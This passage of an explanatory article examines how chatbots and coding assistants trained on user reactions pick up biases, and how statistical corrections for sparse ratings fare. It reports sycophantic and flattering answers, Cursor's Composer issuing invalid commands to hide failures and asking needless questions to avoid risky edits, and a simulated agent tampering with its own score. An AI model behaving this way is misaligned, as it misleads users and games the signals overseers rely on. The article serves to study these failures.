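The researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes from the version with the smaller weight and considered it a reasonable compromise. They suggest that future training could reward predicted hearts only when the answer also scores well for helpfulness. An unprompted farewell would then earn no such reward, provided the helpfulness model gave it a low score.

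### Limiting the influence of reactions

A second team at Meta decided not to use reactions as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They too found that users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. Users also tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the model that predicted thumbs-up scored long answers above useful questions. The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied by topic, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict ratings from the topic regardless of the answer's quality.

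The team's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers for how engaging they were. Predictions of whether a user would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation only helped rank candidate answers, and the best candidates became training examples. This limits the influence of users' reactions, because the chatbot learns from answers that existing models produce instead of searching for whatever gets the highest predicted rating.

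A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In the A/B test, use among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65 per cent as a sign that training has exploited errors in the reward model.

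This safeguard protects engagement, but not necessarily users. Nie and colleagues recognised the twelfth version as a failure because people used it less. The same test would have counted a version as a success if it had kept people talking by flattering them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

They also found that biases can return through the conversations used for training. They hid all emojis from the reward model, so using them could not increase the chatbot's reward, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations, some of which previous versions had written. The team now cleans up those messages before training.

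Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, tried to avoid these problems by combining many reactions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict 39 measures of what users do next, such as agreeing with the chatbot, describing a new insight or returning within a week. The researchers first tested different rewards on simulated users. When agreement was the only reward, the simulated users wrote shorter messages with fewer signs of distress. The researchers concluded that the users were disclosing less, not feeling better. Rewarding longer messages instead encouraged users to dwell on their problems.

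The company released only a version trained on a mixture of 26 measures, after people had reviewed its simulated conversations. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users described an insight in 10.2 per cent of exchanges, up from 9.2, and agreed with the chatbot in 15.0 per cent, up from 13.4. All three measures were part of the reward, so the trial shows that the training worked as designed but not that anyone's mental health improved. Slingshot considered it impractical to measure symptoms at this scale. It argues, correctly, that people have to come back to benefit, but people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back.

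The simulation predicted real users' reactions imperfectly. In simulated conversations, several versions trained on the same mixture made users agree less, whereas real users agreed more. The released version started from a different base model, which may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues also compared simulated and live results for 43 earlier pairs of chatbot strategies. The direction of the change matched in 65 per cent of them, which could have been chance. It matched in 86 per cent of the 14 pairs where both results were statistically significant.

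### Rewarding less sycophancy

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the answers of GPT-5, its next major model, for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

These figures come from a random sample of real answers, so they are more informative than results from prepared questions. But OpenAI also decided what counted as sycophantic. If its measure doesn't count quiet agreement with a user's mistake, both the training and the test will miss it. OpenAI later added a test for emotional reliance when it updated GPT-5's default version in October 2025.

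OpenAI continued to train on users' reactions with GPT-5, which includes a *router* that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness. A router trained this way can still choose poorly, but it doesn't write the answers.

Users' preference for a model and its sycophancy can rise together, even when the company reports using live comparisons only to test the model. In November 2025, xAI gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users without announcing it. In blind comparisons on live traffic, Grok 4.1 beat the previous model 64.78 per cent of the time. From the comparisons alone, it would have looked like a clear improvement. But Gizmodo quotes xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) as giving sycophancy scores of 0.19 and 0.23 for the new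 model's two modes, and 0.07 for the previous model. These figures can't show what caused the increase, or whether Grok 4.1 won because it was more sycophantic.

Companies choose what to publish, so their reports can't show how often such problems occur. Many users had complained about the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI had a reason to explain it. A company whose chatbot became more sycophantic in ways users liked would face less pressure to investigate or report the change.

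### Coding assistants

Programmers' reactions can be more informative than a thumbs-up, because people usually have a practical reason to reject code that doesn't work. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two of its models on them. The first, Tab, suggests the next edit as the user types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

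0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor releases an updated model and collects reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours, so that each training step uses reactions to the current version.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. A model that raised its acceptance rate only by withholding useful but low-confidence suggestions would have had fewer accepted.

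Cursor's second model, Composer, carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a version trained on users' responses as often as every five hours, after checking that it does no worse on a set of tests. In A/B tests, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these small gains are.

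The account is more useful for the two failures it describes in detail. Composer has to issue commands, such as one to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer therefore learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from receiving a negative label. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

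Composer also learned to ask unnecessary clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits. Meta's chatbots had the opposite incentive, because users rarely reacted to a clarifying question. Whether training produces too many questions or too few depends on which messages can receive a good or bad label, even if users want the same thing in both cases.

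Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch with real users than in simulated training, because people trying to get work done will object. They say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher must be better. That condition is easier to meet when a programmer wants an edit and doesn't get one than when a chatbot tells someone what they hoped to hear. It can fail in programming too, because users may keep code with a fault they haven't noticed, much as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved programs that passed only the simplest tests.

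## Which corrections for missing labels carry over to chatbot ratings

A chatbot service is missing ratings for two reasons. Users leave most answers unrated, and nobody can rate an answer the chatbot didn't give. The chance p that the service gets a rating for a particular answer is therefore

p = (chance that the chatbot gives the answer) × (chance that the user rates it)

A chatbot service sets the probability of giving each answer and can record it, as Stripe does when it releases blocked payments at random. Users decide whether to rate the answer, and their decision may depend on how much they liked it. The corrections developed for loans, arrests and clicks can account for the service's choice of answer, but most of them fail to account for users' choice of whether to rate it. Even the corrections that work don't remove the effect an answer's wording may have on its rating.

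### Who leaves a rating

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of records from 372 developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6 per cent of turns, and at least once in 2 per cent of conversations. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of Asta, an AI research tool, rated fewer than 2 per cent of its reports.

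A service can't assume that a silent user is satisfied or dissatisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of users' messages, because satisfied users often end the conversation without saying so. But unhappy users leave too. At Google, developers who stopped using the assistant had written slightly more negative messages in the preceding weeks, although the correlation was weak (0.15).

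Heavy users are also more likely to respond. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of chatbot users in which 81.4 per cent of those who finished the questionnaire used chatbots daily, compared with 28.7 per cent of those who gave up partway. A service knows how often each person uses it, so it can give less weight to heavy users' ratings. This correction, inverse propensity weighting by recorded features, works if satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same features are equally likely to rate.

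If they aren't, weighting can make the estimate worse, as in this invented example.

| | Coding | Role-play | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Thumbs-up | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Thumbs-down | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 25% | 75% | 50% |

The raw average of 50 per cent is correct, but only because two errors cancel. Unhappy users rate more often in coding conversations, and happy users do in role-play. If the service weights each topic by its number of conversations, the estimate falls to 35 per cent. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) describes the same risk in a staff survey, where dissatisfied supervisors might be more likely to respond than satisfied ones, while the opposite is true of other employees.

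### Unhappy users, or users who complain more?

Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Two very different groups of users could have left those ratings.

| | Half the users satisfied | Four in five satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 500 | 800 |
| Share of them who rate | 4% | 2.5% |
| Dissatisfied users | 500 | 200 |
| Share of them who rate | 6% | 15% |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 20 and 30 | 20 and 30 |

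The service has two counts but three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate. More conversations would make the counts more precise but would not show which column is correct. The counts alone are consistent with any share of satisfied users from 2 to 97 per cent.

One more fact would settle it. If dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the share of satisfied users is

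U/(U + D/k)

where U is the number of thumbs-up and D the number of thumbs-down. With k = 1.5 the answer is 50 per cent, and with k = 6 it is 80 per cent.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco tested how much even rough knowledge of rating habits helps. They used a public dataset of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4 and counted scores of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, a standard that about 62.5 per cent of answers met. They sorted the answers into 18 topics and simulated users who rated between 2 and 12 per cent of satisfactory answers, depending on the topic. Unsatisfactory answers were more likely to be rated, by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a set maximum.

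The table gives the error of three estimates, in percentage points.

| Maximum factor | Plain average | Weighted by topic | With knowledge of rating habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but its detailed results start at 2.5 points. The last column comes from a statistical model that starts with two rough guesses, that satisfied users rate about 7 per cent of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. When the maximum factor was 10, four similar models without those guesses missed by 22 to 33 points. When satisfaction had no effect on who rated, the guesses were wrong, and the model that used them did worse than the plain average.

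The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times with a maximum factor of 10. The informed model's 95 per cent range always contained the true figure, but it was typically about 40 points wide, so a service could hardly use it to compare two versions of a chatbot.

The test also favoured the informed model, because the guess of 7 per cent equals the average of the simulated rates. Real rates can be much lower, as they were at Google. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a service can set its own guesses by doubling its thumbs-up rate and dividing its thumbs-down by its thumbs-up. Both steps assume that about half of users are satisfied. For the 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down above, they give a rate of 4 per cent and a factor of 1.5. These are the values in the first column of that table, and the service would get them even if the second column were true. The researchers reply that the model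 treats these figures as loose guesses. But loosening them mainly widens the range, because the counts contain little information to correct a wrong guess, so a service needs to learn how users rate from something other than the same ratings.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes that an AI model could supply the extra information. Its score for a conversation might serve as a shadow variable, a kind of variable that Bücker could not find in credit data. But the score may reflect a user's irritable tone. If irritable users are also more likely to rate, the score is linked to who rates as well as to what they think, and the usual form of the method fails.

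### Weighting whole answers

A judge can't give the exact probability of releasing a defendant, but a language model calculates a probability for every *token*, a word or part of a word, before it picks one at random. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer. To estimate from old ratings how users would rate a new version, a developer can count each rating w times, where

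w = (probability of the answer under the new version) / (probability under the old version)

Dividing by the old version's probability of giving an answer is ordinary inverse propensity weighting. Multiplying by the new version's probability gives the answer the share it would have if the new version were in use. The old version must have had some chance of giving every answer that the new one might give, so the method fails if the old version always picked the most likely token.

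Even when every answer is possible, the weights become unusable as answers get longer. Suppose the old version chooses between two equally likely tokens at each step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent. Each token then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 1 per cent with each token. The *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted ratings that would give about the same precision, is therefore the number of ratings divided by 1.01^T, where T is the number of tokens.

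| Tokens in each answer | Effective sample size of 100,000 ratings |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 90,500 |
| 100 | about 37,000 |
| 500 | about 690 |
| 1,000 | about 5 |

A typical 500-token answer has a weight of about 0.08, while roughly one in a thousand has a weight above 80. *VESPO* (2026) describes the same exponential growth in the weights' variance.

Developers who train a chatbot on answers from a slightly older version already face this problem. They often cap the weights, which makes training steadier but adds bias, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026). Others average the weight per token, but this ignores length. If the new version makes each token 2 per cent more likely, a 100-token answer should have a weight of about 7 and a 500-token answer about 20,000, yet the per-token average is 1.02 for both. The recorded probabilities may also be slightly wrong, because the software that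 serves a chatbot can calculate them differently from the software that trains it, according to *PipelineRL* (2025).

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried weighting on 4,961 real chatbot prompts. They used one model's answers to predict the quality of answers from a larger model, from the same model with different instructions, and from a version told to be unhelpful. The effective sample sizes were between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent of the actual sample size. For an identical copy of the model, the figure was only 26 per cent, when it should have been 100. They suspect errors in the probabilities, which they had recalculated through a commercial interface. A company that records the probabilities as its chatbot writes should have fewer such errors.

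Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample sizes above 80 per cent but didn't fix the method, which ranked pairs of versions correctly 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The old model had produced too few answers like the new versions' answers, and smoothing can't supply users' reactions to answers they never saw. Only 19 to 49 per cent of the old model's answers fell in the range that covered 90 per cent of each new version's own answers.

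Landesberg and Narayan had more success generating new answers and scoring them with a cheap AI judge, whose scores they corrected using a small sample of better labels. The corrected scores ranked 94 per cent of pairs correctly on average. They recommend checking 50 to 200 labels for each new version, and such a check showed that the judge overrated the unhelpful version by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the better labels came from GPT-5, not from users. To learn how users would rate the new answers, a service has to show the answers to some users.

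### Weighting a shorter choice

The weights remain manageable if the service randomises one choice instead of relying on the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. Suppose a chatbot drafts four answers and shows one at random, so each has a propensity of 0.25. A developer who wants to test a new rule for choosing among drafts can keep only the ratings of drafts the rule would have picked, and count each four times. About 25,000 of every 100,000 rated answers will match, however long the answers are.

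The same method works for a random choice between a brief and a detailed style, or between two model versions. Each option has a propensity of 0.5, so no weight exceeds 2. The developer can then estimate how users would react if, for example, programmers got brief answers and everyone else got detailed ones.

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, apply this weighting to the hidden instructions that tell a model how to write. The new rule for choosing instructions can use only those that the old system sometimes used with similar users. Weights become large again when there are many instructions. If the old system chose evenly among 1,000, a new rule that always picks the same one gives each rating collected under that instruction a weight of 1,000. Kiyohara and colleagues reduce the weights by pooling ratings of similar sentences, whichever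 instruction produced them. In their tests, which included personalised film descriptions, this helped most when there were many instructions. The method assumes that users react similarly to similar sentences, which may be wrong if a small change turns criticism into approval.

These weights correct only for which answer the user saw. If 3 per cent of users who see a brief answer rate it, and 1 per cent of those who see a detailed one do, the developer still doesn't know what the rest thought.

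### Model versions in place of judges

Randomly assigning users to model versions, as in an A/B test, is like randomly assigning defendants to judges, because users of one version rate answers that another version would never give. The random assignment also makes it fair to compare the users' recorded reactions.

But versions can't take the place of judges in filling in missing ratings. According to Chen and colleagues, the assignment must be random, and it must change whether the label is visible without changing the label itself. Versions fail the last condition because users form different opinions of different answers, whereas a defendant's risk of missing court is the same whichever judge decides on release. Suppose two versions each have 1,000 conversations, and one gets 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down while the other gets 20 and 15. The second may have fewer unhappy users, or its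 unhappy users may be less inclined to complain. Contraction doesn't help, because the extra ratings for one version don't show what the silent users of the other thought.

Users who quit can also distort the results of a long trial. If 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and half of the other 300 leave, satisfaction among those who remain rises from 70 to 82 per cent, although nobody's opinion has improved. The service should count everyone it assigned to a version, including those who left.

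A service could imitate judges who differ in leniency by randomly varying how insistently it asks for ratings, without changing the chatbot's answers. For example, it could show 1,000 users the usual small buttons and another 1,000 a pop-up request.

| | Small buttons | Pop-up request |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 20 | 180 |
| Thumbs-down | 30 | 120 |
| No rating | 950 | 700 |
| Possible share satisfied | 2–97% | 18–88% |

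The pop-up brought in 250 more ratings, of which 160, or 64 per cent, were positive. That percentage equals the share of satisfied users overall only if the pop-up persuades satisfied and dissatisfied users to respond equally often. Without that assumption, the service can say only that the share is between 18 and 88 per cent. If the pop-up annoys people into pressing thumbs-down, even that range may be wrong, because the request has changed their ratings.

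### Asking at random

A chatbot service can do the equivalent of a random audit by asking for a rating after randomly chosen answers. If it asks after one answer in 200, every answer has a known 0.5 per cent chance of a request, including answers in the middle of a conversation, which Meta's users were less likely to rate than the last one.

If about 70 per cent of users are satisfied, the service needs roughly 900 replies to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points. If one user in five replies, that takes 4,500 requests across 900,000 answers, a number a large service could reach quickly. The service could also ask more often in conversations about health or personal problems, then give those replies less weight in the overall average. Stripe does the same with payments near its cut-off, releasing more of them and giving each one less weight.

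Users asked at random for a rating can refuse, so those who reply are not a random sample. A taxpayer, by contrast, has to face an audit, and a released payment either leads to a dispute or doesn't. Suppose the service asks 1,000 users whether they are satisfied, and 400 reply, of whom 300 say yes. That is 75 per cent of replies, but the share of all 1,000 who are satisfied could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, because the other 600 could all be dissatisfied or all satisfied.

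To narrow the range, the service could follow up a random sample of the 600 who didn't reply, perhaps offering payment. If it contacts 60 and 54 answer, of whom 27 are satisfied, between 27 and 33 of the 60 must be satisfied. Applying those shares to all 600 gives an overall figure of 57 to 63 per cent, before allowing for sampling error of several points. This assumes that payment doesn't change the answers people give.

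*How many federal employees are not satisfied?* suggests a cheaper approach based on when replies arrive. If the first replies are mostly complaints and later ones are more positive, people who never reply may be even more satisfied. This assumes that a trend continues where there are no data, as does extrapolating from lenient judges to one who releases everyone.

Other signs of satisfaction can cover more users. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages and found a positive or negative tone in about 8 per cent of turns, 13 times as many turns as had ratings. The classifications matched human readers' judgements in 75 per cent of a sample. But about seven in eight of these messages were negative, and a satisfied user who stops writing leaves no message to classify.

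Whether someone comes back is recorded for every user, so it doesn't matter if some decline to give a rating. But return visits depend on much besides quality. Asta's users returned after 62.3 per cent of the reports that an AI judged good and 54.7 per cent of those it judged poor.

### Discarding the chatbot's own data

Ensign and colleagues' correction for predictive policing filters the crimes police discover but keeps every crime residents report. A chatbot service has no equivalent of those reports, because users rate only what its own system wrote. If it discarded all the data its own system helped produce, it would have no user ratings left.

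Partial discarding is useful if a developer trains a chatbot to copy the answers that users liked. Suppose the chatbot gives 9,000 brief answers and 1,000 detailed ones, and users press thumbs-up on 5 per cent of each. The training data will then have 450 brief answers and 50 detailed ones, so the next version will again write nine brief answers for every detailed one, even though users like both equally. Keeping only one in nine of the brief answers leaves 50 of each. This is the same correction as in policing, applied to answer styles instead of areas, and it requires a record of how often the chatbot used each style for comparable requests.

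A reward model that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up doesn't need this correction if its training data also includes the answers that users saw but didn't give a thumbs-up. With 450 thumbs-ups from 9,000 answers and 50 from 1,000, the rate is 5 per cent in both cases. Discarding brief answers would only reduce the training data.

Discarding some of the ratings doesn't show what users who gave no rating thought. If users who are unhappy with brief answers rarely rate them, the remaining ratings will still underrepresent their dissatisfaction.

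| Method | What it requires | Verdict for chatbot ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting raters by topic or usage | Among similar users, satisfaction doesn't affect who rates | Often fails, and can increase the error |
| Adjusting for known rating habits | Outside evidence of how much likelier unhappy users are to rate | Only as good as that evidence |
| Weighting whole answers by their probability | Accurate probabilities and versions that write very similar answers | Fails for long answers |
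| Weighting a short choice, such as style, draft or version | A random choice with a recorded probability | Works for which answer users saw, but not for who rated it |
| Random assignment to model versions | Every assigned user counts, including those who leave | Compares recorded reactions fairly, but can't fill in missing ones |
| Randomly varying how insistently the service asks | The request changes who rates but not their opinion | Gives a range, or one figure under a strong assumption |
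| Requests after randomly chosen answers | Most users reply, or the service follows up those who don't | The most promising, but refusals leave uncertainty |
| Discarding over-represented answers | A record of how often the chatbot gave each kind | Useful when training copies liked answers, unnecessary for a reward model that learns rates |

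## Correcting ratings that the answer itself has shaped

Comparisons between judges assume that the choice of judge doesn't change how a released defendant behaves. A similar assumption fails for chatbot ratings, because an answer's wording affects how users rate it. Randomly assigning users to chatbot versions therefore gives an unbiased estimate of how much users approve of each version, but not of how many users it helps.

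Suppose a company randomly gives users either plain or flattering answers, and every user leaves a rating. The figures are invented.

| | Plain answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users the answer helps | 70% | 70% |
| Thumbs-up from users it helps | 75% | 90% |
| Thumbs-up from the others | 25% | 40% |
| Thumbs-up overall | 60% | 75% |

A perfect A/B test would show a gain of 15 points, even though no user would be better off. The tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-4o and Meta ran on heart reactions had the same limitation. A worse chatbot can even win such a test. At the rates in the table, a flattering version that helped only 40 per cent of users would get 60 per cent approval, the same as the plain version.

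Guerdan and colleagues describe a medical case in which a decision changes both the target and the recorded label. Enrolling patients in a treatment programme can improve their health while raising their medical costs. If researchers measured illness by cost, even a perfectly randomised trial would appear to show that the programme made people sicker.

Arrest records would have a similar problem even if police patrolled everywhere, because officers would still choose what to record. To correct chatbot ratings, developers have to change what they measure or how they use the measurements.

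### Waiting for the result

One remedy is to ask users for ratings after they know how the advice turned out. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, this reversed the harm to simulated customers. A language model played each customer, decided what to buy, learned whether the product met the customer's requirement and then picked which of two assistants had given better service.

Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulated results are sometimes wrong. If the model that predicts the result isn't given what the assistant told the customer, its mistakes can't depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

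They then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, who asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. After that, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
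| Average purchase score, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have concluded that the two assistants were about equally good. Real people took part in this experiment, but they made imaginary purchases, and a language model produced the ratings used for training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a chatbot would learn from real users' later ratings.

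Later ratings also bring back the problem of selective labels. Customers who bought nothing learned no more about the products, so those whom the assistant had steered away from a suitable one had no reason to complain. An assistant trained this way might avoid bad ratings by discouraging users from acting, much as the booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to talk users out of booking. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the simulated customer the facts about every product, which supplies the missing information. This is possible in a simulated shop, but nobody can show a real user what would have happened if they had stayed in a job they left.

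Some users never recognise a bad result. In the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, 0.048 per cent contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018 per cent contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Both percentages are likely to be too low, because people may not return to the same conversation to report what happened. Users who had acted against their values often expressed regret, but most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships because of it. A later rating would therefore probably reveal many of the regretted actions but few of the false beliefs.

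Researchers can also measure the result of an answer instead of asking for another rating. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. Yet these conversations had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual ones. A chatbot rewarded whenever people followed its advice would therefore have scored well without measurably improving their long-term well-being. A company could use a similar trial to compare two versions of a chatbot, but it would get only one average per version, whereas training needs a reward for each answer.

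### Rewording the answer

A developer could have a second model rewrite every answer in the same neutral style and ask people other than the user to rate the rewrites. If the rewriting removed all the flattery in the first example, both versions would get the same approval.

Some evidence suggests that a model can change an answer's wording without changing its substance. In an experiment reported in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a model rewrote replies to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong. The rewritten replies sounded more receptive to the asker but kept the same verdict and reasons. Participants preferred them, including those who didn't sympathise with the asker. In one set of comparisons, the preference was about four times as strong when the original reply came from a person as when it came from a model, possibly because the model's replies already sounded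 receptive.

Rewriting can also reduce bias in AI judges, which tend to favour their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a model rewrote both competitors' answers in the same humorous style. The bias score fell from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent for a large Qwen model and from 8.4 to 5.9 per cent for a small one. Some bias remained, so it may also depend on content. The earlier experiment made replies warmer instead of neutral, and this one used AI judges, so neither shows what a chatbot would learn from people's ratings of neutral versions.

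Neutral wording would probably leave the bigger problem in place, because a neutral version of "you did nothing wrong" still takes the user's side. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, taking the user's side raised quality ratings, but a friendly tone had no significant effect. The labels would also depend on the second model, which might drop a warning or make a guess sound certain. The chatbot could then learn to write answers that look good after rewriting.

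Having someone other than the user rate the answers may help, even without rewriting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions may favour answers that repeat the mistakes they themselves hold. They conjecture that training on other people's ratings would make chatbots less sycophantic, but they didn't test this. However, other people can find it harder to judge whether an answer met the user's needs.

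*MedArena* (2026) describes a way to adjust for style without changing the answers. Clinicians chose between answers from two models, and the researchers estimated the probability that they preferred model A's answer as

1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + Σ w_k·z_k))

Here s_A and s_B are the models' underlying skill, and each z_k is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, headings, lists, bold text or citations. The weights w_k measure how much each feature sways clinicians. The formula accounts for these features, so s_A − s_B compares the models as if they wrote in the same style.

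This works for features that software can count, but agreement with a mistaken user is much harder to measure. The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. If one model's answers are longer because they include facts that clinicians need, the adjustment will attribute part of that model's advantage to length.

### Judging an answer the user didn't receive

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action a system takes from the action a supervisor judges. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out the first, asks the supervisor about the second and learns only from that judgement.

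Suppose one action interferes with the scoring so that every score rises by 10. In ordinary training, the system would learn to repeat that action, because the action raises its own score. With *decoupled approval*, the 10 points go to whatever action the supervisor happens to be judging. On average, every action benefits equally, so their ranking stays the same. Uesato and colleagues prove that the interference then leaves the average training step unchanged, provided it adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor judges.

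They tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's score, and the agent could move the blocks. A neural network took the place of the human supervisor. With ordinary training, the agent tampered with the blocks in 78 per cent of episodes. When it learned from approval of the action it had just taken, the best version tampered in 18 per cent. With decoupled approval, the rate fell to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent whose reward didn't depend on the blocks.

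A chatbot service could show the user one answer and ask for a rating of another draft. This might help if earlier compliments had put the user in a generous mood, which would raise the rating of any draft equally. But it wouldn't help when the rated draft itself contains the flattery. In the first example, flattering drafts would still get 75 per cent approval and plain ones 60 per cent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of interference violate their assumption in this way.

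Decoupled approval also depends on how well the supervisor can predict an action's consequences. Users can't report how advice turned out if they never received it, so the method is hard to combine with later ratings.

### Correcting approval with expert labels

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many cheap labels with a few reliable ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula, which estimates the true average as

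average cheap label − average of (cheap label − reliable label)

The second average covers only the small sample that has both kinds of label. The cheap labels in that work come from an AI judge, but the formula also works with users' thumbs-up ratings.

Suppose experts correctly judge 400 random answers from each version in the first example. For the flattering version, approval is on average 5 points higher than the share of users helped, and for the plain version it is 10 points lower. After correction, the estimate for both versions is 70 per cent, so the 15-point gain disappears.

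However, even with millions of user ratings, the corrected difference has a margin of error of about 6.4 points. The company would get about the same margin from the 800 expert labels alone. User ratings add little here because they often disagree with the experts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes PPI++, a refinement that adjusts how much weight such ratings get. In this example, giving them about half their usual weight would reduce the margin to about 5.5 points.

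The experts also have to check a representative sample of the answers whose average they are correcting. The basic formula does not work if they check mainly answers that users complained about. Each version needs its own sample. If the company added the plain version's 10-point correction to the flattering version's 75 per cent, it would wrongly conclude that flattery helped 85 per cent of users.

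Landesberg and Narayan relate this kind of error to the *surrogate paradox*, in which a change improves a measure that is normally linked to the target but makes the target worse. They also found that 95 per cent confidence intervals based on an AI judge's uncorrected scores missed the true value in all 50 of their test runs. With correction, the intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time, although the "true" values came from GPT-5. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports testing the method on a public benchmark and a live A/B test, with reliable labels from people.

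These methods correct the average for a finished version of the chatbot. To correct the reward during training, a developer would have to predict how much approval differs from real help for each answer, and keep collecting expert labels as the chatbot changed. The correction is also only as accurate as the experts' labels, and the experts read the same wording as users. In the study by Wen and colleagues, paid evaluators approved more wrong answers after training had made the explanations more convincing.

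### Letting a language model judge

A company could replace users' ratings with a language model's, since the model can check every answer and has no personal stake in being told it is right. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports that an AI judge often failed to recognise corrections that users' feedback had made possible.

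The researchers planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions. In one example, they removed part of a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer twice, once with feedback describing the error and once without. They also used 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. In these cases, the stronger of the two revising models fixed 89 per cent of the problems with feedback and 70 per cent without.

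The table covers only cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other one didn't. A perfect judge would always prefer the revision with feedback.

| Type of error and revising model | Cases | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
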